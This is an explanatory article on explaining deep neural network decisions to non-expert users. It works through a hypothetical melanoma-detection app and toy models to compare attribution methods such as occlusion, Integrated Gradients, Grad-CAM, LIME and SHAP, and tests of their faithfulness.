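# Explaining the Decisions of Deep Neural Networks to Non-Expert Users

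## What an explanation for a non-expert has to achieve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to tell people why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. Much of this research concerns deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set automatically during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of the people affected by the output are not engineers. In the preface to the conference proceedings *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Guidotti, Schmid and Longo (2025) distinguish two groups of non-expert users, professionals in the field the system serves and people who use it privately. Both groups lack training in machine learning, so a doctor can be an expert in medicine and a non-expert in this sense.

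In a hypothetical case, a woman photographs a mole on her forearm with her phone, and an app returns the label "melanoma" with a score of 0.87. She needs to know how often the app is wrong and whether to see a doctor this week. Her family doctor, who can examine the mole himself, needs to know which features of the photo the score is based on, because a ragged border would be medically relevant and a smear on the lens would not. The app's developer cares less about this photo than about whether the same features drive the score in thousands of others.

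*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a similar split in medicine: clinicians want to inspect how much each factor contributed, while patients want an accessible explanation that does not alarm them. Explanation tools have mostly served developers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) calls this an "expert-centric bias": data scientists build methods for themselves that other people fail to understand. Non-experts may not be asking about the network. According to earlier research reviewed in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025), users put understanding the input data ahead of understanding the model's internals.

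### What the network computes

To a computer the photo is a grid of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, with one number each for red, green and blue, there are 150,528 of them. A deep network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them, and typically replaces any negative result with zero. The multipliers in those sums are the weights, and one such sum with its cut-off is a neuron. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation. The last layer produces one number per label, which a final formula turns into scores between 0 and 1. (A score of 0.87 is not an 87% chance of melanoma unless somebody has checked the scores against biopsies.)

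During training, an algorithm runs the network on photos with known diagnoses and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. It finds that direction by computing a gradient, which is the rate at which one number changes when another changes a little. Explanation methods apply the same calculation to the input, measuring how fast the melanoma score changes as a given pixel gets darker.

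A gradient describes how a network's score responds to small changes at one input, and it can be quite wrong about another input. For example, a toy network might score a mole from two numbers between 0 and 1, the darkness of the mole (*a*) and the darkness of the skin around it (*b*). The network has two hidden neurons, max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*), and its score is their sum. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, the activations are 0.5 and 0, so the score is 0.5. The gradient is +1 for *a* and −1 for *b*, so darkening the mole slightly raises the score and darkening the skin slightly lowers it. For a pale mole on dark skin, the two signs swap.

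Anyone can read the toy network's weights and see that it measures contrast. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a similar standard as the strictest sense of transparency, in which a person can step through all of a model's calculations in a reasonable time. An ordinary image classifier has around 25 million weights. Reading one per second without a break would take about 289 days, and the reader still wouldn't know why the network made a particular decision. Lipton adds that even supposedly simple kinds of model can grow too large to follow, so a long list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact network.

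Reading the neurons instead of the weights does not help much. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that becomes active for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars. One hypothesis is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by using a combination of neurons for each property, with the combinations overlapping. If that is right, an engineer who knows which neurons were active for the mole still does not know what each one stands for.

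### Behaviour and mechanism

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural interpretability as studying a model through input-output pairs while treating the model itself as a black box, and mechanistic interpretability as studying the activations and weights that produce the output. Someone who has only the app can build a behavioural explanation of the mole result by blurring the border in the photo and checking whether the score drops, but a mechanistic explanation requires access to the network itself.

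The difference matters because two networks can behave identically but work differently inside. Suppose a second toy network has three hidden neurons, max(0, *a* − *b*), *a* and *b*, and its score is 2·max(0, *a* − *b*) − *a* + *b*. It gives exactly the same score as the first network for every possible photo, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. But the first network has a neuron that responds only when the mole is lighter than the skin, and the second does not. That difference is harmless here because the scores always match. With real networks, people can only confirm agreement on the inputs they have tried, and Barez and colleagues worry that one network may rely on robust features while another that seems to behave identically relies on a shortcut that fails on new data.

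Gradient methods fall in between. Calculating a gradient efficiently requires the network's weights, so in that respect these methods look inside the network. But the result describes how the output depends on the input. Both toy networks have the gradient +1 and −1 at the photo above, whatever their neurons are doing. Bereska and Gavves place attribution, meaning any method that scores each part of the input for its contribution, in its own category between behavioural and mechanistic methods. Barez and colleagues note that an attribution map estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel but doesn't show how the network represents the pixels or uses them from layer to layer.

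*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings of "mechanistic" in use, two of which describe research communities more than methods. Of the two technical meanings, the narrow one requires evidence that some internal component causes the output, while the broad one covers any description of a model's internals. The broad meaning is more useful for sorting the explanations that reach lay people, but an explanation can fit it without showing what caused the output. For example, finding information about colour in an activation does not show that the melanoma score depends on it. Testing that requires changing the activation and checking whether the score changes.

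Explanations also differ in scope. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call an explanation local if it gives the reasons for a specific decision, such as one rejected loan, and global if it gives the patterns a model follows in general. The woman with the mole wants a local explanation, while the developer, who is looking for a bias across all photos, wants a global one. Combining many local explanations may or may not produce a global one.

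Explanations also differ in when developers introduce them. A developer can train a network first and add an explanation method afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation, or can design the network so that people can read its intermediate steps. Lipton gives the post-hoc example of justifying a tumour's label by pointing to similar tumours. He notes that people's explanations of their own decisions are also post-hoc, and are often useful even though they don't reveal how the brain works. Supporters of readable designs say that these give more faithful explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that this claim should not be accepted without evidence. They cite as a warning the case of attention, a set of internal weights in language networks that governs how much each word contributes at a given step. Researchers treated attention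 as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

### Four ways for an explanation to be good

Suppose that most of the melanoma photos in the training set came from one clinic, that the clinic's camera darkened the corners of every picture, and that the network's score now depends mainly on dark corners. The woman's phone happens to darken corners too. The app could show her any of the following:

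- The sentence "The mole has an irregular border and uneven colour", from a separate text generator trained on dermatologists' notes.
- Her photo with the four corners marked in red.
- A rule: "Photos from this model of phone usually come out as melanoma."
- A notice: "Of every 100 moles with this score, 30 are melanomas. Have a doctor look at it within two weeks."

The sentence about the border is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a recent survey, still evaluates explanations by the same two criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a text generator that learned from human explanations, much like the one here. They suspect that a plausible but unfaithful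 explanation may be the worst kind in legal settings, such as when a judge reads the explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

The red corners are the reverse. They describe what drove the score, and the woman would probably take them for a bug.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) reports that researchers often measure plausibility by asking people, or by comparing the model's highlights with highlights that people drew. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as relative to the user's knowledge and biases, so the result depends on who is asked. These methods don't work for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could see whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. They also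 think it is a mistake to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will be inaccurate for some inputs. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

The rule about phones is good in a third way, called simulatability. This is how well a person who has seen explanations can predict the network's output on new inputs. Lipton's older, stricter use of the word meant carrying out the calculation oneself. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests. In forward simulation, the person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person gets an input, the output and an explanation, and says what change to the input would produce a different output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) changed the second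 test so that the person predicts the output for an input edited by someone else.

They also found that such tests are easy to get wrong. Many explanations reveal the model's output, so the test examples must differ from the explained ones, and a baseline group must see the same examples without explanations. With these controls, explanations clearly improved the predictions of 32 undergraduates with some computer science or statistics background for only a few combinations of method and task. The students' ratings of the explanations' quality did not predict how much the explanations helped. The sample was small and fairly expert, but the result is direct evidence that people's ratings of an explanation do not measure what they learned from it.

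The relationship between simulatability and faithfulness is less settled. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relays the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which a human or a language model does the predicting. The phone rule is a problem for any simple version of that view, because it would do well in a forward test even though the network never receives the model of the phone as an input. The rule would fail a counterfactual test that brightened the corners of the image but kept the phone and the mole the same. The result therefore depends a good deal on which test was run and who took it. Researchers now often let a language model stand in for the human, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a stand-in can make its predictions without using the explanation at all.

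The notice with the two-week deadline doesn't explain how the network works, but it may be the most useful of the four for the woman. Helping someone decide or act is a separate standard for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to test this on the real task, for example with doctors making diagnoses, and to compare the results with how much a human's explanation helps. They add that the time available also matters, since a doctor at the bedside has minutes to decide, while a scientist may have days.

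Better decisions still do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the highlighted words more than the punctuation and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing any answer.

### Where explanations go wrong

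Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?* that an explanation succeeds only if the model's prediction is accurate, the explanation method is faithful and addresses what the user needs, and the user understands the result and can use it properly. They sort failures by whether they come from the system or the user.

On the system's side, an explanation is misleading if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful, and the user may be unable to notice either. An explanation can also be contradictory. Its parts may conflict, for instance when a map counts the mole's colour towards melanoma and its border against, although the doctor knows that the two go together. Explanations may be unstable, so that a second photo taken a moment later gets the same label but a different map. Two methods may also give conflicting explanations of the same photo. Bove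 and colleagues do not blame the method for all of this, because some networks change their output abruptly between similar inputs, and a faithful explanation then has to change abruptly too.

The form of an explanation may not match the user's question. In one design workshop, many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the lists of important factors that a diagnosis tool gave them. An explanation may also be counterintuitive, meaning that its content clashes with what an expert already knows. Readers, especially lay readers, also draw biased inferences. They find longer explanations more plausible than short ones, and in some studies, providing any explanation, good or bad, raised trust.

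The scheme looks too generous to gradient methods, which Bove and colleagues count as faithful by design because an exact formula defines them. The formula does make a correctly computed gradient accurate as a number, but a person looking at a coloured map takes it to show why the network predicted melanoma, which is a much larger claim. Barez and colleagues report that some attribution methods hardly respond to changes in the model's weights, while others respond to changes in the input that make no difference to the model.

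Bove and colleagues want developers to check faithfulness first, because this is a technical job that needs no users and because everything on the user's side assumes that the explanation is faithful. The example of the dark corners shows why the order matters. A doctor who sees four red corners will find them absurd, and the explanation would fail in a survey of doctors. But if the developer has already established that the map is faithful, the same reaction points to a fault in the network. Bove and colleagues also accept that a counterintuitive explanation need not be a failure, because it can help people find and fix problems in the system.

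## Highlighting the parts of the input that mattered

Software usually shows attribution scores on a photo as a coloured overlay, called a heat map or saliency map, like the four red corners on the photo of the mole. In a text, it shades the words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method rests on mathematical assumptions that users rarely see, and that two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction without either being wrong.

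A toy model with two features is enough to show this. Suppose an app scores moles on how dark they are (*a*) and how ragged their border is (*b*), each from 0 to 1:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = 2*a* + 4*ab*

Darkness alone adds up to 2 points. A ragged border adds nothing on a pale mole and up to 4 points on a dark one. If the woman's mole has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, its score is 6. Attribution methods differ in how many of those points they assign to the border.

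### Occlusion

The most direct way to find out whether part of a photo mattered is to cover it and run the network again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), researchers covered different parts of an image with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. The score for each patch is the drop that covering it causes:

score of patch *i* = *f*(photo) − *f*(photo with patch *i* covered)

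Occlusion covers parts of the photo and shows the user a map that is brightest where covering lowered the model's score most. It is a behavioural method, which means it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so anyone with the app can use it.

Covering a single pixel has a negligible effect, according to *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021), so occlusion requires choosing a larger patch, which limits how fine the map can be. Each position of the patch also needs its own run of the network. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues timed 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. Occlusion was the slowest, at 11 seconds per photo on one graphics processor, while nine of the others took less than a tenth of a second.

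In the toy model, hiding a feature means setting it to 0. Hiding darkness lowers the score from 6 to 0, and hiding the ragged border lowers it from 6 to 2, so occlusion credits 6 points to darkness and 4 to the border. These credits add up to 10, although the score is only 6. Occlusion counts the 4 points for being both dark and ragged twice, because they disappear when either feature is hidden.

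Occlusion can also miss parts of the input that mattered. For example, a network might predict melanoma whenever at least one corner of the photo is dark. If all four corners are dark, covering them one at a time never changes the score, so the map leaves them all unmarked.

Partly covered photos are also unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when an experiment alters pixels, the score may drop only because the network has never encountered such an image. A grey square on the mole could lower the melanoma score for that reason.

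### Plain gradients

Gradients give every pixel a score at once. The software runs the network forwards once and then calculates backwards through its layers, which yields the gradient of the melanoma score for each number in the photo. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw a saliency map for a given image and label. The usual formula ignores whether the effect is positive or negative:

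score of pixel *i* = |∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*|

The user sees a fine-grained but often noisy map. It took 32 milliseconds in the tests by Nishankar and colleagues.

A common variant keeps the sign and multiplies each gradient by the value of the input. In the toy model, the gradient is 2 + 4*b* for darkness and 4*a* for the border. For the woman's mole, these are 6 and 4, and multiplying by the input values, which are both 1, leaves them unchanged. The results match those from occlusion, including the double counting, because the toy score rises in a straight line when only one feature changes. With a real network, the two methods generally differ.

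The main weakness of gradients is that they describe only the effects of tiny changes. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x*, the only input, is responsible for the entire output. Similarly, if a mole is already so dark that darkening it further would not raise the score, a gradient map can leave the mole blank.

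SmoothGrad reduces the noise in these maps by adding random noise to many copies of the photo and averaging their gradients. However, a cleaner map does not necessarily reflect the network's computation more accurately. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient variant, looked much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

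### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat regions. A developer first chooses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image. The software then fades the photo in from the baseline in small equal steps and computes the gradient at every step. For each pixel, it averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

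IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

Here *x* is the photo, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photo.

In the toy model with baseline (0, 0), darkness and raggedness increase together, so both equal α at each step. The gradient for darkness is 2 + 4α, which rises from 2 to 6 and averages 4. The gradient for raggedness is 4α, which averages 2. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns 4 points to darkness and 2 to raggedness, splitting equally the 4 points that depend on both features.

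These scores add up to 6 because that is the difference between the score of the photo and the score of the baseline. In each small step, the score changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's change, so adding up all the steps gives the total difference. Researchers call this property completeness.

A computer can take only a limited number of steps, so the sum is approximate. For the toy model, Sundararajan and colleagues' approximation formula gives 4.5 and 2.5 with four steps, which add up to 7, and 4.02 and 2.02 with 100 steps. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, but a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend that developers check the sum. For image networks, Nishankar and colleagues measured about half a second per explanation, and the user again sees a pixel-by-pixel map.

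Like plain gradients, Integrated Gradients gives identical attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues require this of a good attribution method, since an attribution should not depend on how the network is implemented.

The original paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and proves four replacement results. Each holds for a different set of axioms within a specified class of methods, so a developer who rejects any axiom in a set has no reason to accept the corresponding result as an argument for Integrated Gradients.

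### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that produces the smooth red and yellow blobs often seen over photos. Its developers designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small sets of weights across the image. In such a network a layer's activation is a stack of grids, or feature maps, and each cell corresponds roughly to a region of the photo. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer:

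1. Compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map *Aₖ* to get one weight, αₖ, for that map.
3. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replace negative totals with zero.
4. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the photo and colour it.

Steps 2 and 3 give the formula max(0, Σₖ αₖ*Aₖ*). Suppose there are only two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. If their activations at the mole are 4 and 1, the total there is 1.8. If their activations at a corner are 1 and 5, the total is −0.5, which the formula changes to 0, so Grad-CAM shows nothing there. The user therefore cannot tell a region that counted against melanoma from one that had no effect.

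The whole Grad-CAM calculation took 27 milliseconds in tests by Nishankar and colleagues. The last grid often has only 7 by 7 cells, so on a photo of 224 by 224 pixels each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. If a small mole fits inside one square, the map can't separate its border from its centre. According to *GRALIS* (2026), Grad-CAM also lacks completeness, so a user can't read its colours as shares of the score. Grad-CAM does not apply to the toy model because that model has no grid.

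Grad-CAM is also less dependable on some newer networks. Nishankar and colleagues checked whether the pixel Grad-CAM rated most important fell inside a box drawn around the object in each photo. It did 98% of the time on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 55% of the time on one version of EfficientViT, a newer design in which distant parts of the image exchange information. A randomly chosen pixel would fall inside the box 61% of the time. The ranking of attribution methods also changed between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relation.

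A map can highlight the object without being faithful to what the model used. For the app that relies on dark corners, a faithful map would highlight the corners instead of the object, so it would fail this test on nearly every photo.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It replaces the network with a much simpler model that imitates it around one input. The software first divides the photo into super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It greys out random selections of these patches to make many altered photos, and it runs the network on all of them. Then it fits a linear model, which gives each patch a fixed number of points and adds up the points of the visible patches. Altered photos that are closer to the original get more weight in the fit. Formally,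 LIME looks for the linear model *g* with the smallest total of

π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *z* runs over the altered photos and π(*z*) is the weight of each. A limit on the number of patches with non-zero points keeps the explanation short.

The user sees the few highest-scoring patches, with the rest of the photo in grey. For text, words take the place of patches, and the display is often a short bar chart. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that lay people may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features than with other forms of model, and that nobody can take in hundreds of weights. LIME needs no access to the network's internals. In 2016 it took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network. Nishankar and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds with newer hardware and different networks.

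LIME's result depends on how much weight it gives to versions close to the original. The toy model has four on-off versions, with scores of 6 for both features, 2 for darkness alone, and 0 for the border alone or neither feature. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit gives 4 points to darkness and 2 to the border. If a version loses two thirds of its weight for each feature that is off, the fit gives 5 and 3. As the weighting narrows further, the fit approaches occlusion's 6 and 4. Each fit is correct for its weighting, but someone who sees only the bar chart can't tell which weighting produced it.

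LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance, because it samples the altered photos at random. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Developers can run LIME several times and check whether the same patches rank highest. They can also report how well the linear model matched the network on the altered photos, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest. A poor match would suggest to the user that no short list of patches describes the network's behaviour near this photo.

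### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to a broad class of attribution methods under the name SHAP. Here the features are the team members, and the model's score is the team's earnings. Features are added one at a time, and each is credited with the change in score when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

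The toy model's two features can be added in only two orders. If darkness comes first, it contributes 2, and the border then contributes 4. If the border comes first, it contributes 0, and darkness then contributes 6. Darkness therefore averages 4 and the border 2, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

In general, with *d* features and *v*(*S*) as the score when only the features in the set *S* are present, the value of feature *i* is

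φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP is the only additive attribution method with three properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. They also report user studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than earlier methods. This agreement is evidence that the explanations are plausible to people, but not direct evidence that they are faithful to the model.

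Integrated Gradients and Shapley values sometimes disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire score of 1 to the smaller feature, while the Shapley method attributes 0.5 to each. The researchers consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

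Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features already make more than a million sets, and a photo has 150,528 numbers. In practice, software groups the pixels into patches and samples some of the sets. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits a linear model to these samples as LIME does, but with weights that make the fit reproduce the Shapley values. The user sees how much each feature pushed the score up or down from a starting value.

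### The baseline is part of the question

Many attributions compare the input with an alternative, or baseline, even when the display doesn't show one. For the toy model, the baseline (0, 0) is a pale mole with a smooth border. Someone could equally well compare the woman's mole with a pale ragged one, (0, 1), or a dark smooth one, (1, 0). The table gives the points for darkness and border, in that order.

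| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) | Baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in score to explain | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Occlusion | (6, 4) | (6, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Gradient × (input − baseline) | (6, 4) | (6, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Integrated Gradients | (4, 2) | (6, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Shapley values | (4, 2) | (6, 0) | (0, 4) |

The methods attribute 0, 2 or 4 points to the border, depending on the baseline and the method, even though the mole and the model stay the same. In the last two columns, only one feature differs from the baseline, and all four methods give the same result. For this model, the methods differ only in how they divide the joint effect of several features.

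Sarpong and Commey work through a similar example and conclude that the different answers are all valid because they answer different questions. A patient probably wants to know why her mole scored higher than healthy skin, while a dermatologist who sees harmless dark moles every day may want to know what sets this one apart from those. A map with no stated baseline leaves each to assume it answers their own question. A caption such as "compared with a dark mole that has a smooth border" would prevent this.

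Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects. But the formula for Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. If the clinic's camera turned the corners completely black, and the network's score depended on those corners, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would assign them no importance. Covering them with a black patch would also miss their effect. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the baseline itself scores close to zero, and this check might reveal the problem here, since an all-black image also has dark corners.

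Averaging many photos can produce a uniform grey baseline, which is also an unusual image. A straight path from an artificial baseline to the photo passes through images unlike any in the training data, where training did not control the gradients. Developers can instead start from a blurred copy of the photo, or use many real photos as baselines and average the results. Using real photos gives a more representative comparison but is harder to explain to a patient.

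Shapley values raise the same issue because they require deciding what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to replace the absent feature with values from other cases, regardless of the remaining features. In a loan application, this could produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The alternative is to use values that usually occur with the remaining features, but then the explanation mixes the model's behavior with correlations in the data. Sarpong and Commey cite researchers on both sides of this dispute and ask authors to state which version they used.

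### Highlighting words

Language models receive text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and turn each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so gradient methods measure the effect of small changes to the embedding instead, as *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Adding up the results for all the numbers in an embedding gives one score per token. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline, and they acknowledge that it corresponds to no valid input. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP are simpler to apply because they can delete words and run the model again.

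Highlighting single words can show people with no training in machine learning that a program is relying on irrelevant evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. One explanation highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

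More often, the meaning of a sentence depends on several words together. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that describes a hard journey but says the view "made it worth it". A reader would learn very little from separate scores for "made", "it", "worth" and "it". *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* also notes that SHAP is computationally demanding on long texts. Even 50 words have about a million billion possible subsets, but grouping them into five phrases reduces that number to 32.

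CafGa is a tool that lets users choose how to group the words in a text. They can start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then select phrases to separate out. A chatbot returns text, but computing an attribution requires a number, so the user also specifies a test, such as whether the answer contains "no". The software deletes different groups of words, collects ten answers to each shortened text, and records the proportion that pass the test. Kernel SHAP then turns these proportions into a score for each group.

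In the developers' example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly advises against sending a customer who does not want raw meat to a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences identifies the two relevant sentences but not the relevant facts in them. When the user separates phrases such as "signature and only dish", those phrases receive high scores, and CafGa's fidelity measure rises from 0.77 to 0.96. CafGa calculates this measure by deleting or restoring the highest-scoring groups of text first and tracking how quickly the output changes. Boyle and colleagues admit that this is somewhat circular, because the explanation also comes from deleting text.

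In a small user study, six people with machine-learning experience and four novices used CafGa to create explanations. On a scale from 1 to 7, the novices rated its ease of use at 3.0 on average and the experienced users at 5.0. Yet the novices rated it 6.3 for helping them understand the language model, slightly higher than the experienced users' 5.8. Four other people, all with machine-learning training, then compared these explanations with the output of two automatic methods. They chose the human-made explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, compared with 28% for MExGen and 8% for PartitionSHAP.

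These results are reasonable evidence for letting people choose the units, but much weaker evidence about non-experts, since only four took part and none of them judged the finished explanations. The study also measured what people found helpful, not whether they could predict the model's answers. Users may keep regrouping words until the highlights match what they already believed. The fidelity measure is partly meant to guard against this.

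### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows which part of an image mattered, but not which feature of that part. If the map colours a whole mole red, the reason could be the mole's colour, its border, its size or a hair lying across it. A dermatologist will probably think of a medical feature and a patient may think of size, but neither can check this from the map. Some researchers have therefore built maps that also name a concept for each region.

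Some properties belong to the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a network that labels photos "retro" because of their sepia tint. No selection of patches can explain that label, because the tint is everywhere. The app could have a similar fault if it responded to the overall colour cast of one clinic's camera. LIME would still list the top patches, and a user would naturally look for the reason there.

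The way a map is displayed can also hide information. Before comparing methods, Nishankar and colleagues discard the signs of all scores and rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. An app that did this would show evidence against melanoma in the same colour as evidence for it. It would also make a map of very weak effects look as vivid as a map of strong ones.

Even correct and complete scores do not show how the network combined the parts. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses neither the interactions between features nor the logic of the network. In the restaurant example, high scores for the right phrases show that the answer depended on those phrases, but the user drew the stronger conclusion that the model had reasoned correctly from them.

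The toy model shows how much these explanations can leave out. Suppose another app uses the score 4*a* + 2*b*, so that darkness and a ragged border count separately. The woman's mole again scores 6. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values again attribute 4 points to darkness and 2 to the border, so she would see the same explanation from both apps. But a pale mole with a ragged border would score 2 in this app and 0 in the original.

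## Testing whether the highlighted parts are the ones the model used

Suppose the melanoma app highlights the corners of a photo but not the mole. Either the network relies on the corners or the attribution method has misrepresented the network, and nobody can tell which by looking at the map. A map that highlights the mole is no more reliable, since a faulty method can produce a sensible map for a faulty network. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, warn that judging explanations by eye can reduce trust in a model that works or, worse, reinforce trust in one that doesn't.

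Researchers have no correct map to compare with, so they use indirect tests. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. In the best-known tests of faithfulness, researchers change the photo, the training data or the network, then check whether the change has the effect they would expect if the map were right.

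### Deleting and inserting parts

The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the map highlights the pixels that mattered, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred or empty image and restores pixels in the same order, and the output should then rise quickly if the map is right. The score for each test is the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

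The toy model 2*a* + 4*ab*, which scores a mole on its darkness and its ragged border, gives the woman's mole 6 points. If a map ranks darkness first, deletion produces the scores 6, 0 and 0, with an area of 3. If it ranks the border first, the scores are 6, 2 and 0, with an area of 5. The smaller area makes darkness first the better ranking, and insertion gives the same result. But both tests use only the order of the parts, not the size of their scores. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both rank darkness first, so they get identical results, even though occlusion gives the border 4 points and Integrated Gradients gives it 2.

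The result also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. The zeros above stand for a pale, smooth mole. If the replacement values come from a dark, smooth mole instead, ranking darkness first gives 6, 6 and 2, while ranking the border first gives 6, 2 and 2, so the border-first map now scores better.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of reversal occurs even with linear models. When zeros replace the deleted values, occlusion and Integrated Gradients are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. When deletion means adding random noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best. In the paper's tests of more than 15 attribution methods on an image network with over 2,000 photos, the deletion ranking again depended heavily on the replacement, so a developer could choose the one that makes a favoured method win.

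Their insertion rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of the score came from steps where the image was very unlike the training data. The test starts from an image containing only the replacement, so it favours whichever map most quickly restores a picture the network can recognise.

As with occlusion, a score may fall during deletion only because the picture looks strange. Picard and colleagues found that the replacements best at removing information also produced the most unusual images. They propose generating a replacement image for each network, which improves this trade-off.

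The way patches are deleted matters in medical imaging too. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. When they painted the deleted patches black, the methods had deletion areas of 0.346 to 0.358, while deleting patches in random order gave 0.355. On that evidence, none of the maps was much use. They then left the image unchanged and excluded the patches from the network's attention calculation instead. Random order now gave 0.512, while the two best methods, one of them Grad-CAM, gave 0.336.

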